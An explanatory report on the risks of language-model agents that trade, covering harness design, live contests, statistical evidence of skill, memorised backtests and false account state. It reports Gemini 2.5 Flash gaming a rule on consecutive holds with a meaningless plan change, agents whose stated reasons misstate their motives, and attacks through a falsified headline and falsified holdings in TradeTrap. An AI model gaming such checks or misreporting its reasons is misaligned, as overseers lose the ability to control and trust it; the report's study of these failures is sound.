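# Risks of letting language-model agents trade and make financial decisions

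## What does it mean to let a language model trade?

A language-model trading agent is a program in which a language model reads market data, decides on trades and sends orders. The language model is a neural network of the kind behind chatbots, which takes in text and produces text. It can trade only through the harness, the ordinary software that supplies its data, keeps its records and passes on or blocks its orders. Complete systems of this kind began to appear around 2022, and some now trade with real money. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) collected 185 studies on the subject and its background up to September 2026. In 80 of them, a system issued trading decisions and the researchers followed the results in a live market, a simulation or a backtest (a test of a trading strategy on past market data).

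Computers have traded for decades, so firms and regulators have experience with how trading programs go wrong. A language model can also go wrong in some new ways. For example, it can misread its own trading account, or give a fluent reason for an order that has little to do with why it placed the order. Following a single decision from start to finish makes it easier to see where such errors can enter.

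### One decision, from data to order

The agent works in cycles. *Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave six models $10,000 each to trade on prediction markets, exchanges where a contract pays out if a stated event happens, and ran a cycle roughly every 15 to 45 minutes. The harness began each cycle by fetching current prices and paying out any contracts whose outcome was known. It then sent the model this information as text, along with account details such as cash, holdings, open orders and past trades. The model could search the web and write notes for later cycles before returning its decisions to buy or sell, with optional reasons. The harness checked every order against the account's cash and limits, sent the ones that passed to the exchange, and then compared its own records with the exchange's.

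Suppose an agent has $10,000 in cash and owns no shares. The harness looks up a share's price, $50, and two news stories about the company, and puts them into a prompt, the text that the model will read. In *LiveTradeBench* (2025), a test of models on stocks and prediction markets, the prices, news and account details in the prompt change at every step, while the goals, some investing principles, the list of available assets and the required answer format stay fixed. The model responds with an order to buy 20 shares at no more than $50.20 each, and gives the company's growing sales as the reason.

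The model's answer has to be in a form that a program can read. *LiveTradeBench* requires JSON, a plain format of labelled fields, with one field for the reasoning and another for the fraction of the account to hold in each asset, including cash. Other harnesses let the model make tool calls, which are structured requests that the harness carries out. In *PredictionMarketBench* (2026), which replays past prediction markets, the model could make several calls at each step or none, and doing nothing is often a sensible trading decision.

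The harness then checks that the market is open and that the account holds the $1,004 that the purchase could cost. If so, it sends the order to a broker, who reports that the agent has bought 20 shares at $50. The harness records 20 shares and $9,000 in cash, and the next cycle starts from that record. *AI-Trader* (2025), another live benchmark, describes this process as a closed loop of observing, reasoning and acting, in which the results of each action become part of the next observation.

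The harness determines what the model remembers between decisions. In *PredictionMarketBench*, the model started afresh every five minutes from a written summary of cash, prices and positions. In the market experiments of *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026), agents had to update two private text files before they could forecast a price or place an order. One file held their plans for the coming rounds, and the other held their observations and past mistakes. Designers also do not trust the model to get the facts of the account right unaided. The instructions for the agent in *LiveMACE* (2026), which trades with pretend money, include the line "Never guess prices/account/positions; use tools." However, the model may fail to follow such an instruction, whereas a check in the harness does not depend on the model.

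### What can happen to the twenty shares

The 20 shares are now a position: an amount of an asset held, or owed after selling borrowed units. If the price climbs to $60, the account is worth $10,200. If it then drops to $45, the account is worth $9,900. The agent has lost only 1% since the start, but its drawdown, the fall from the account's highest point to a later low, is $300, or about 2.9%. Zhang and colleagues recorded every agent's largest drawdown because an agent can have a very bad month that its final return doesn't show.

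A stop-loss is a rule that closes a position once its loss reaches a set size. With a 10% stop-loss, a fall from the purchase price of $50 to $45 would trigger a sale, but the sale price isn't guaranteed. If bad news arrives overnight and the share opens at $38, it sells at about $38. The harness or the broker can enforce the rule by watching the price continuously and selling even if the model would have held the share. If the stop-loss is only written in the model's plan, nothing happens until the next cycle, and the model may then postpone the sale.

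The agent could also have bet against the company. In a short sale, the trader borrows 20 shares, sells them for $1,000, and must later buy 20 shares to give back. If the price falls to $45 a share, they cost $900 and the trader makes $100, less the borrowing fee. If it rises to $120, they cost $2,400 and the trader loses $1,400 plus the fee. Someone who buys $1,000 worth of shares can lose at most $1,000, but a short seller's loss has no limit because the share price can keep rising.

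Leverage, or trading with borrowed money, multiplies gains and losses, so an agent that uses it can do far more harm with the same mistake. An agent that adds $4,000 of borrowed money to $1,000 of its own can buy 100 shares instead of 20. A 10% fall in the price then costs $500, half of what it put in, and a 20% fall costs everything, though a broker will normally force a sale before that point. *Prediction Arena* ruled out leverage, so no agent could lose more than its $10,000.

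### Older trading programs

A conventional trading algorithm follows rules that a programmer wrote. A simple one might buy 20 shares whenever the average price over the last 50 days rises above the average over the last 200, and sell them when it falls below. It can act in a fraction of a second, and given the same prices it places the same order every time. But it cannot use a news story unless something else first turns the story into a number. A language model can read the story directly, as well as the company's accounts and the small print of a contract, and this is the main attraction of using one. However, language models are slower. The agents in *Prediction Arena* and *PredictionMarketBench* acted at intervals of between 5 and 45 minutes, which is too slow for any strategy that depends on being first.

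The two kinds of program also differ in how well people can oversee them. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Observability in Finance*, argue that the existing rules for trading algorithms and financial models rest on three assumptions, and that language-model agents break all of them. One is that someone has written down the logic behind a decision, so that others can inspect it. An agent instead explains its decision in free text, which can misstate why it acted. Another is that the firm's books, which staff reconcile every day, contain the system's whole state. An agent may also keep its own notes and beliefs, which shape later orders.

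Ren and colleagues illustrate the point with an invented case. An altered headline announces an upgrade of the chip maker NVIDIA. The agent stores the belief that the company's outlook is positive, buys 2,000 shares two days later, and buys another 1,000 two days after that. The record of orders shows what the agent ordered and when, but not that a false headline led to both purchases.

The remaining assumption is that a program that has passed its tests will do the same thing on the same inputs until the firm changes it. Developers can turn down the randomness with which a model picks its words, as *PredictionMarketBench* did, but Ren and colleagues report that agents' decisions still do not reliably repeat on identical inputs. The model can also change without the firm doing anything, because most firms would rent it from a vendor, and vendors update their models.

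This contrast slightly overstates how readable the older programs' logic is. Xia and colleagues point out that conventional quantitative finance typically relies on machine-learning models that predict prices without giving reasons, and nobody can read the logic of those models either. Still, such a model outputs a number, and a fixed rule usually turns that number into an order. With a language-model agent, the step from forecast to order also depends on the model's judgment.

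A reinforcement-learning trader learns by trial and error. The program tries out trades, usually on past or simulated prices, receives a numerical reward such as the profit, and adjusts itself to earn more. Its behavior depends heavily on the reward. If the reward counts profit and ignores risk, the trader isn't trained to avoid a bet that could empty the account. A language model, by contrast, has learned mostly from text that people wrote, which gives it general knowledge and habits unrelated to trading. The two types now overlap, because some developers train language models further on trading rewards, as both surveys note. An agent trained this way could have the weaknesses of both.

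### Good decisions that lose money

A model that writes software can run the program and find out at once whether it works, but a model that trades can't test its decisions this way. For example, a prediction-market contract might cost 20 cents and pay a dollar if an event happens, which implies a chance of about 20%. If an agent correctly works out that the chance is 30%, buying is the right decision and makes an average profit of 10 cents per contract, but the agent still loses its whole stake 70% of the time.

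Repeating the bet helps, but slowly. If the agent makes ten unrelated bets of this kind, one contract each, it still has about a 15% chance of losing money overall. An agent with no insight, buying ten such contracts whose true chance is 20%, has about a 32% chance of making a profit before fees. Ten trades are therefore weak evidence about which agent to hire, and the agents themselves can learn little from them. The harness in *Prediction Arena* gave each model a summary of its recent patterns of winning and losing to help it manage its positions, but such a summary doesn't distinguish a run of luck from a pattern worth learning from.

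The results also come late. A contract on an election may take months to pay out, and it may take years to learn whether the reasons for buying a share were right. In the meantime the price moves every day, possibly for unrelated reasons. The agent or its supervisor has to decide whether a falling price is evidence that the trade was a mistake, and the money may be lost before the answer is clear.

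### How much do people hand over?

A person can give an agent more or less control over trades. At the lowest level, the agent only suggests trading the 20 shares, and the person decides and places the order. One level up, the agent prepares the order and waits for the person to approve it. At the highest level, the person chooses the account, the permitted assets and the largest permitted trade. The agent then trades within those limits without asking for approval, and the person finds out about the 20 shares afterwards.

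Having a person approve every order is a middle course, and its safety depends on that person's attention. An agent that runs every 15 minutes, day and night, goes through 96 cycles a day, and the person may soon be approving its orders out of habit.

The best recent figures on how much autonomy UK financial firms give AI agents come from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey conducted with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 196 firms responded, and 105 of them completed the full version, which included detailed questions about agents. Of those 105, 80% used agents to support human decisions, 46% had agents that could act within predefined rules, and 22% had agents with conditional autonomy, which need a person's approval for certain actions. Only 2%, or about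 two firms, had broadly autonomous agents, which can start and complete actions with little real-time human involvement. The categories overlap because one firm can run several kinds of agent.

These figures cover every use of agents in a financial firm, and the most common uses were office productivity and coding. An agent that acts "within predefined rules" may well be sorting invoices. A much smaller share of firms, no more than 9% even with plans for the coming year included, expected to use agents for sensitive activities such as executing trades, starting payments or approving outcomes for customers. The survey relies on self-reports from the firms that took part, so it cannot give a rate for the whole industry.

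Other evidence also shows that financial firms have adopted AI widely without giving it the authority to trade. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades by itself, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Financial Times report of November 13. Two weeks later, Lyudvig (2026) reported in *AI Adoption Accelerates in Capital Markets, but Autonomy Remains Limited* that nearly half of the firms in another survey regularly used generative AI. A global survey summarised by the law firm Burges Salmon found that over half of financial firms were experimenting with agents and around 21% had moved beyond the pilot stage.

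Professional traders do not expect agents to replace them soon. Those interviewed in *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, November 20, 2026) gave two reasons: the risk that an agent goes rogue, and the value of relationships between people. Their own jobs are at stake, so their view should be discounted somewhat. But relationships do matter in markets such as corporate bonds, where a large trade often begins with a conversation. Bond traders from Wellington Management, T. Rowe Price and other asset managers raised another obstacle at a conference in Boston. According to *FILS US 2026* (Barnes, 2026), they welcomed AI and automation but warned that their obligations to clients must remain the governing constraint. A manager who invests other people's savings is responsible for each trade, even if an agent proposed it.

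Private investors answer only to themselves, yet most are cautious about AI. In research by the FCA, 16% of consumers used AI for their personal finances, mainly to summarise, explain or compare information, and they were less willing to use it the more autonomy it had. But 13% of all consumers would give an AI real-time access to their banking and financial data. Those who want to go further no longer need to build anything themselves, because the American retail broker Robinhood offers accounts in which a customer's agent can trade.

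## Do language-model traders make money, and how could anyone tell?

Most language-model agents that have traded in public have lost money or earned less than simple alternatives, such as buying and holding an index fund. A few have made large profits. But most of these trials lasted only weeks, when luck affects returns much more than skill does, so the results are weak evidence of a model's ability.

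### Alpha Arena

In the best-known trial, six models traded cryptocurrency with real money from October 18 to November 3, 2025. Nof1, which organised the trial, reports in *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* that each model had $10,000 and the same instructions. The models traded perpetual futures, contracts that let a trader bet on a coin's price rising or falling, usually with leverage. Every two to three minutes, software sent each model recent prices, indicators computed from them, and the state of its account. The models received no news, and no person intervened.

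Two of the six models made money. ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* lists the final balances shared by the lab's founder, Jay Azhang. Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can't trade crypto* gives each model's profit or loss, which implies a second set of balances.

| Model | Final balance, ForkLog | Final balance, from Protos |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Max | $12,231 | $12,232 |
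| DeepSeek V3.1 | $10,489 | $10,489 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $5,799 | $6,919 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $5,445 | $4,329 |
| Grok 4 | $4,208 | $5,469 |
| GPT-5 | $4,126 | $3,733 |

The two outlets' figures agree for the two winners but differ by up to about $1,260 for the other four, enough to reverse the order of Gemini and Grok. Neither outlet explains the difference. By either set of figures, the six accounts together lost between 28% and 30% of their $60,000.

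The contest's results depended heavily on its end date. Protos reports that Qwen3 Max and DeepSeek V3.1 had both doubled their money by October 27. A week later, DeepSeek's gain was down to 5%.

Leverage explains much of these swings. On October 19, Claude Sonnet 4.5 bought about $67,000 worth of bitcoin contracts with an account worth about $10,300. Over the next 16 hours the harness prompted the model 443 times, and each time it kept the position. The price rose 2.8% and reached the model's profit target, for a gain of about $1,840 before fees, or 18% of the account. A fall of 1.5% would have triggered its stop-loss and cost about $1,030.

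Nof1 put more weight on the models' habits than on their ranking, because the habits recurred across several trial runs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rarely bet on a falling price, while Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro often did. Gemini made the most trades in the contest, 238, while Claude made 38. All six models made money on only 25% to 30% of their trades, so Qwen3 Max, which made a profit, must have gained more on its winning trades, on average, than it lost on its losing ones.

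The habits also depended on the instructions. Early versions of the harness listed prices from newest to oldest and labeled them that way, but several models still read them as oldest to newest and got the market's direction wrong. Using "free collateral" and "available cash" for the same thing made some models slower to act. In one test, the harness allowed no more than three "hold" decisions in a row. Gemini 2.5 Flash's private reasoning contained complaints about the rule, and the model issued a meaningless change of plan to reset the count, then went back to holding.

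The models took large positions partly because of the prompt. In development runs, they made so many small trades that fees wiped out their gains, so Nof1 introduced leverage and encouraged fewer, larger positions. Because the contest tested each model with only one prompt, its results can't be used to determine whether the model or the prompt produced a given trading behavior.

### Later live trials

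The next round, season 1.5, ran from November 20 to early December 2025. 新浪网's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026), a Chinese report on both rounds, describes how eight models traded tokens that track the Nasdaq 100 index and US technology shares such as Tesla and NVIDIA. Each model ran four accounts of $10,000: one with no added rules, one with compulsory stop-losses, one in which it was given the other models' balances, and one with the limits on leverage lifted. Only 6 of the 32 accounts made a profit, and all 32 together lost about a third of their money.

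Grok 4.20 did best, with a return of 12.11% over its four accounts and 34.59% in the one where it could see its rivals. Reports of this round also differ, since the podcast Limitless put Grok's profit at 60%. Qwen3 Max and DeepSeek V3.1, the two winners of season 1, each had about $5,950 left of $10,000 shortly after the close, according to the website Aigazine. Where the models could see their rivals, Qwen made 1,418 trades and Grok made 158. By late November 2026 season 2 had not started, and the lab planned to use it mainly to test its own model.

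A trial at the University of Hong Kong began in April 2026 and covered newer models. HKU Business School's *Testing AI in the Real World* reports on the first six weeks, in which ten agents traded currencies, precious metals and the S&P index on live data. Each had $100,000, but the school does not say whether the money was real. Qwen3.5 Plus gained 9.9%, GPT-5.4 roughly broke even, Claude Opus 4.6 made a substantial loss, and DeepSeek V3.2 came last with a loss of 15.1%. Claude and DeepSeek were among three models that made more than 1,000 trades each. It is unclear which model won, because the school credits Qwen with the highest return in one place and Kimi K2.5 in another.

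The largest real-money record comes from *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026), which follows two groups of agents. The first group traded through 3,505 accounts that ordinary users funded and configured themselves. These agents all ran on Qwen3-235B and traded 12 joke cryptocurrencies for 21 days in early 2026. Neither group showed any skill at predicting whether prices would rise or fall, and the second group lost money and did worse than ordinary retail traders.

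Sina reports that the median model made money in only two of the 11 live contests that the research group Flat Circle tracked. The contests share many models and some overlap in time, so they are not 11 independent tests. But the results make it unlikely that models lost money in Alpha Arena only because of its design.

Live trading results for the strongest models of late 2026 are scarce. The nearest substitute is Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, which tests models on running small businesses with real money. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each ran five businesses with $1,000 apiece, and that all 15 lost money. GPT-6.2 Astra came first with an average loss of $89 and no sales. Few new businesses turn a profit in three days, whoever runs them, so these results are very weak evidence about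 trading.

### How long a record would have to be

The Sharpe ratio is a common measure of return relative to risk. It divides the average excess return, meaning the return above the risk-free rate, by the standard deviation of excess returns. If an agent's yearly excess return has a mean of μ and a standard deviation of σ, its true Sharpe ratio is μ/σ. Over T years, the observed average typically misses μ by σ/√T. Dividing that error by σ gives the typical error in the ratio, called its standard error, which is about 1/√T.

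Season 1 of Alpha Arena lasted 17 days, or 0.047 years, so the standard error of an agent's annualized Sharpe ratio was about 4.6. An agent with no skill would show a ratio above 4.6 or below −4.6 about a third of the time. A long-run ratio of 1 would be excellent for most funds.

It takes about four years of returns to distinguish a true annual Sharpe ratio of 1 from zero, because the standard error has to fall to about 0.5. Even then, the agent's observed ratio would be statistically distinguishable from zero only about half the time. Raising that chance to 80% would take about eight years, and vendors usually replace a model long before that.

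The average return depends only on the first and last balances, so checking the account every minute doesn't shorten the wait. But frequent readings quickly show how much the balance swings. A short contest can therefore establish that a model takes huge risks or trades too often, but not whether it has any skill. This supports the organisers' decision to study the models' habits.

In *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, Wang (2026) tested six models in simulated US trading, for about a year at a time. The 95% interval for a run's Sharpe ratio was typically 3.9 wide, which agrees with the formula's standard error of 1. Two runs of the same model over the same period, differing only in their random seed, ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average. The best and worst models of 2026 were only 8.7 points apart, so a contest that runs each model once can easily rank them in the wrong order.

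### What the model has already read

A backtest can cover many years in an afternoon, but a language model's training data may describe what happened in those years. The model's knowledge cutoff is the date after which its training data contain little or nothing, and a backtest on an earlier period may test its memory instead of its trading skill. For example, an agent that buys NVIDIA shares in a simulated January 2023 may have found good reasons to do so, or it may be recalling that the price later rose sharply.

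Models remember past market data. *Look-Ahead-Bench* (2026) describes an experiment in which GPT-4o recalled closing values of the S&P 500 to within 1% for dates in its training period, but its errors were far larger for later dates. Ren and colleagues describe tests in which telling models to ignore later knowledge did not stop them from recalling it.

*Profit Mirage* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) found that trading agents performed much worse after their model's training cutoff. The study tested five published agent designs on Nasdaq 100 stocks, all running on GPT-4o, whose cutoff was October 2023. One test covered the second and third quarters of 2021 and the other covered the second half of 2024. The market rose by a little over 13% in each period. In the later test, the agents' Sharpe ratios were lower by between 51.48% (QuantAgent) and 62.23% (FinCON), and their total returns were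 lower by 50% to 72%.

The figure is a weak basis for generalizing. By the formula above, a ratio measured over half a year has a standard error of about 1.4. The five designs shared a model, a list of stocks and the same two periods, so they aren't five independent confirmations. Two periods with similar market returns can also differ in which stocks rose and how smoothly they rose.

Li and colleagues have other evidence that points to memory. When they altered the news, prices and indicators they gave the agents from 2022 and early 2023, 69% to 82% of the predictions stayed the same. An agent could also ignore its inputs for other reasons, such as a tendency to always recommend buying. But a similar effect appears when researchers hide a company's identity. In *From Knowing to Doing* (2026), a model recommended buying more of a Chinese stock as a "defensive blue-chip" when it was given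 the ticker. Given the same numbers without the ticker, it declined to trade in all 25 cases.

How much memory inflates a backtest depends on the task. Ren and colleagues describe a comparison in which a model trained only on text published before each test year had a Sharpe ratio of 0.95, while two models without this restriction reached 1.53 and 1.76, so more than half of the apparent predictability was genuine. Wang found that GPT-5.6 Luna could recall how individual stocks had moved in 2022, naming the right direction 75% of the time, yet showing it the companies' names did not improve its forecasts. Testers cannot assume in advance that memory will have so little effect, and hiding the names may not prevent the problem, since models can infer them from small clues.

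The data can leak the future as well. Many backtests match news to prices by date, so a headline published at 4:05 p.m. is paired with that day's 4:00 p.m. closing price. Wang tested a simple rule that bought a stock on good earnings news and bet against it on bad news. The rule earned 0.32% per trade with this mistake, but lost 0.067% per trade when the test withheld each headline until its publication and traded at the next market opening.

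### A test on unread months

*StockBench* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) avoided the memory problem by testing models only on months after their training cutoffs. Thirteen models traded 20 large US stocks over 82 trading days, from March 3 to June 30, 2025. Each started with $100,000 in cash, received prices, news and company data every day, and went through the period three times. The study compared them with a passive portfolio of equal amounts of all 20 stocks, bought on the first day and held.

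Eight of the 13 models earned more than the passive portfolio, which returned 0.4%, although Chen and colleagues write in their summary that most models struggled to beat it. The highest return was 2.5%, from a reasoning version of Qwen3, while GPT-5 made 0.3% and the smallest model, GPT-OSS-20B, lost 2.8%. All the models had smaller drawdowns than the passive portfolio's 15.2%.

Differences of one or two points are small compared with chance variation. Kimi-K2, which ranked first on return and risk combined, made 1.9% on average, with a standard deviation of 1.7 points between runs. The ranking also changed with the market. Every model did worse than the passive portfolio from January to April 2025, when prices fell, and better from May to August, when they rose. GPT-OSS-120B went from last place to first. *StockBench* solves one problem by using months after the models' training cutoffs,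 but this creates another, because a recent model always has few such months.

### Trading costs and repeated tries

*StockBench* also left out trading costs, which would have reduced the agents' small leads over a portfolio that never traded after the first day. Agents in Alpha Arena paid real fees. Protos reports that in 17 days Qwen3 Max paid $1,654 and Gemini 2.5 Pro paid $1,331, or 17% and 13% of their starting money. Fees grow with the size of a position, so leverage multiplies them too.

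Even tiny trading costs may exceed the profit from a weak but real signal. When Wang ranked stocks by how positive GPT-5.6 Luna rated their headlines, the ranking was slightly related to the next day's returns. But 82% of the top stocks changed every day, and a cost of 0.027% on each purchase and sale would have erased the profit.

Frequent trading also multiplies the losses of an agent without skill. In *PredictionMarketBench*, a small model, GPT-4.1 nano, lost $110.62 over four past prediction markets, while a program that traded at random lost $5.13. The model did roughly as badly as chance on each contract, losing about 5 cents to the random program's 6, but it traded 25 times as many contracts (2,077 compared with 83).

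Testing many strategies can also make a worthless one look good. Suppose a developer tries 20 worthless strategies, and each has a 5% chance of looking good by luck. The chance that at least one looks good is 64%, and the developer is likely to publish or fund that one. The best of the 32 accounts in season 1.5 may also have done well by luck.

Developers can guard against this by keeping some data for a final test, but choosing the test days at random can still inflate scores. EconoTimes' *Random Validation Days Inflated AI Trading Scores, Everesteer Tests Show* describes agents that predicted which futures contracts would do best. In 26 of 28 runs, their rank-correlation scores were more than 0.2 higher on randomly chosen days than on a private test. Testing in chronological order produced smaller gaps. Random days probably inflate scores because they fall between days the developer has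 already used, and markets often behave similarly from one day to the next.

### Skill or a rising market?

An agent that buys shares in a rising market makes money without skill. Analysts therefore subtract the part of its return that comes from exposure to the market and to broad groups such as growth stocks. Skill at picking stocks would show up in the remainder, called alpha.

Wang made this separation for 91 runs of six small and mid-size models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5. The models traded 56 large US stocks in the crash and recovery of 2020, the falling market of 2022, and the rising market of January to November 2026, with trading costs and correctly timed news. No run had a statistically significant alpha, but an alpha below roughly 14% a year would not have stood out in a single run. Averaging over all runs gives a more precise estimate of −2.3% a year, with a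 95% interval from −4.7% to 0.1%.

Scoring each decision is another way to check for skill, and it doesn't require years of returns. Wang compared the agents' 9,101 purchases and sales with random choices from the same sector on the same day. The average run ranked at the 54th percentile, compared with the 50th expected from an agent with no skill. The agents favoured companies with good news, but in a test with two of the models, the agents earned about as much when Wang removed the headlines or replaced them with another company's.

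In 2026 an index fund returned 12.1% and a simple trend-following rule returned 19.0%, while no model averaged more than 8.1%. In 2022 every model lost less than the index fund, mainly because each held a lot of cash. The agents timed the 2020 crash badly. On average they had 69% of their money in stocks at the market's peak, 14% at its low, and only 42% at the end of June, after most of the recovery.

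These agents answered one prompt a week and had no tools or private data. A stronger model with better information might do better, but its developer would have to demonstrate that, because both the Hong Kong trial and *LiveTradeBench* found that models with high scores on general tests did not reliably trade well.

### From forecast to profit

An agent can forecast well and still lose money. *The Losing Winner*, a 2025 workshop paper by Jang, Kim and Zhang, describes an agent that "predicts the market but loses money". This can happen if an agent is usually right but loses more when it is wrong than it gains when it is right. If it gains $1 on 60% of its trades and loses $2 on the rest, it loses 20 cents per trade on average. The disposition effect, the tendency to sell winning positions and keep losing ones, can produce this pattern.

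The price matters as much as the forecast. An agent that correctly gives an event a 90% chance will be right nine times out of ten, but if it pays 95 cents for a contract that pays a dollar only if the event happens, it loses an average of 5 cents per contract.

An agent that forecasts well can also lose money by betting too much. Suppose a contract costs 20 cents and has a 30% chance of paying $1. An agent with $10,000 that stakes half its account each time triples the account when it wins and halves it when it loses. After ten bets with the expected three wins, it has about $2,100 left. An agent that stakes a tenth each time would have about $13,100 after the same ten results.

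*Beyond Forecasting* (2026) held an agent's forecasts fixed and changed only how it turned them into trades. Rules for which bets to take, how large to make them and how much to risk clearly improved the results. The findings are preliminary and come from a modest sample, but they are consistent with the arithmetic.

To size a trade well, an agent must know how confident it should be, and models tend to be overconfident. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) tested several models on 300 prediction-market questions. Claude Opus 4.5 did best, but its confidence still differed from its accuracy by 12 percentage points on average. For GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning, the gap was almost 40 points.

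The same test measured the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower is better, and answering 50% to every question scores 0.25. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.227. Kimi-K2, Qwen3-235B and GPT-5.2 scored between 0.346 and 0.433, so they would have scored better by answering 50% every time, even though they picked the right outcome about two times in three. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) also found that models were overconfident, especially about events they thought likely. GPT-4.1's probabilities were fairly accurate up to about 70%, but their accuracy dropped sharply above that.

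Overconfidence loses money because it makes losing bets look profitable. Suppose a contract costs 75 cents and pays $1 if an event happens, and the event's true chance is 70%. A model that estimates the chance at 90% calculates an expected profit of 15 cents, but the bet loses 5 cents on average. The more overconfident the model is, the better the bet looks and the more it is likely to stake. Alpha Arena's prompt created this risk by tying the size of a position to the model's stated confidence. Qwen3 Max reported the highest confidence and took the largest positions, and Nof1 found that the models' stated confidence appeared unrelated to how well they traded.

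## Why do they lose track of what they own and what is true?

A hallucinated state is an agent's belief about its account or the market that the records do not support. For example, an agent may report that it still holds nine shares it sold yesterday, or quote an inflation figure that nobody has published yet. This differs from a wrong forecast because nobody knows tomorrow's price, whereas the broker's records show how many shares the account holds today. An agent that starts from the wrong share count can reason well and still place a ruinous order.

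*Agent-Diff* (2026), a test of agents on business software, distinguishes between inventing a state and forgetting a real one. A trading agent may fail to buy shares it should buy because it wrongly believes it already owns them, or it may buy shares again because it forgot it owns them.

These false beliefs have four main sources. The model can invent a number, work from stale or missing data, make a mistake while carrying figures through many steps, or accept a false record, which may come from an attacker or a software fault.

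### An account made of text

Language models keep nothing between calls, so an agent works from a written description of its account, not the account itself. The harness writes part of that description, and the agent wrote the rest in earlier calls. In *Dissecting AI Trading*, the agent's new notes replaced the old ones every period.

This makes all four errors easy. A model continues a text with words that are likely to follow, so if the prompt lacks a figure, the model may make up a plausible one. The prompt also describes the account as it was when the harness wrote it, so the description is out of date if an order fills a second later. When the agent copies figures from old notes into new ones, it treats any copying error as fact in the next cycle. If the new notes replace the old, the agent has no original to check, and a false balance looks the same as a true one in the text.

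A conventional trading program can also hold a wrong number. But it stores its position as a number and updates it by arithmetic, so it doesn't misread its position or make up a figure to fill a gap.

*Large Language Models and Stock Investing* (2026) lists errors of this kind that models made when analysing stocks. They filled in missing values badly, reused old values from earlier answers, and miscalculated weighted sums. Sometimes they read only part of a document without reporting it. When asked to correct a mistake, they often gave a new, confidently worded answer that still contained the mistake, so telling an agent to double-check its own notes is a weak safeguard.

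An agent's review of its own work can still be useful. *AllPath* (Zhang, 2026) describes a personal trading agent that has traded pretend money at live prices since August 2026 and reviews its own day every night. In one review, the agent found that the limits on its NVIDIA position had never worked. The rules gave the limits in percent, such as 12, but the strategy gave its target as a fraction, 0.2. No fraction of an account reaches 12, so every purchase passed. The agent proposed a correction, and the operator approved it.

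### Buying the same hundred shares five times

Suppose an agent has $10,000 and decides to put a fifth of it into a share that costs $20. It buys 100 shares for $2,000. At the next cycle, a fault makes the harness report that the account holds none, so the agent makes the same decision and buys 100 more. If this keeps happening, after five cycles the agent has spent all its cash on 500 shares, but the harness still reports that it owns none.

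The whole account is now in one company, so a 10% fall in the share price costs $1,000 instead of the $200 the agent meant to risk. The agent won't sell to limit the loss, because it is acting as if it owns no shares. For the same reason, it won't carry out a stop-loss that exists only in its plan. Each of the five orders was reasonable given the prompt, so a person who approved them one at a time might not have noticed a problem.

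If the harness reports cash correctly, the model could still detect the error, because the balance falls from $10,000 to $8,000 and then to $6,000 while the holdings stay at zero. If the model misses this mismatch, it keeps buying until the cash runs out.

The opposite error has no such stopping point. Suppose the agent owns 100 shares and wants to sell them, but the harness reports 100 shares at every cycle, even after a sale. If the account allows short selling, five sales of 100 shares leave the agent owing 400. Each sale adds cash, so the account's cash balance rises even as the risk grows. If the price then rises from $20 to $30, buying back the 400 shares costs $4,000 more than the agent received for them.

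### What happened in TradeTrap

In *TradeTrap*, Yan, Mei and colleagues (2025) deliberately produced both errors. They tested two common designs, an adaptive one in which the model decides which tools to use and when, and a procedural one in which it goes through fixed stages of analysis, decision and execution. Each agent started with $5,000 and traded about 100 stocks from the Nasdaq 100 on replayed prices for October 2025, with no trading fees. The researchers corrupted one part of the system at a time. In the most relevant test, they falsified only the holdings that the agent read, while a separate log kept the true ones.

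| | Adaptive, true record | Adaptive, false record | Procedural, true record | Procedural, false record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total return | 7.81% | 9.83% | 0.91% | −61.02% |
| Largest drawdown | 2.33% | 3.12% | 1.59% | 91.97% |
| Average size of all positions, relative to the account | 75% | 88% | 21% | 647% |
| Largest share of the account in one stock | 39% | 63% | 19% | 100% |

The adaptive agent read at every step that it held none of a certain stock, so it kept buying more. Prices rose that month, so the mistake increased its profit. An owner who looked only at the return would not have seen that the agent at one point had 63% of its money in a single company.

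The procedural agent kept selling because it read that it always held the stock. The account allowed short selling, so the agent's short position grew while the market rose. Its positions averaged more than six times the value of the account. The account fell as much as 92% from its peak and ended the month at $1,928.82. A real broker would normally have closed the position much earlier, so the size of the loss partly reflects what the simulation permitted.

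The ruined account also had a Sharpe ratio of 1.98, which would normally indicate excellent trading. This can happen because the ratio uses the average of daily percentage changes. An account that falls by 90% one day and triples the next has an average daily change of +55%, but it has lost 70% of its money. A supervisor who relies on this measure alone could miss a huge loss.

Yan and colleagues conclude that procedural agents are especially vulnerable to false account records because their fixed logic acts on whatever it reads. The experiment doesn't establish this, because the two designs received opposite false records. The adaptive agent's error could at worst use up its cash, while the procedural agent's error had no such limit. A fair comparison would give both designs the same false record and the same permission to sell short. The experiment does show that one wrong number can ruin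 an account even when everything else is intact.

Subtler corruption, in which the researchers added fake trades to the agents' stored histories, did less damage. The adaptive agent's return fell from 7.81% to 1.88%, and the procedural agent's from 0.99% to −0.17%. Differences of this size over one month could partly be luck, and they would be harder for an owner to notice than a collapse.

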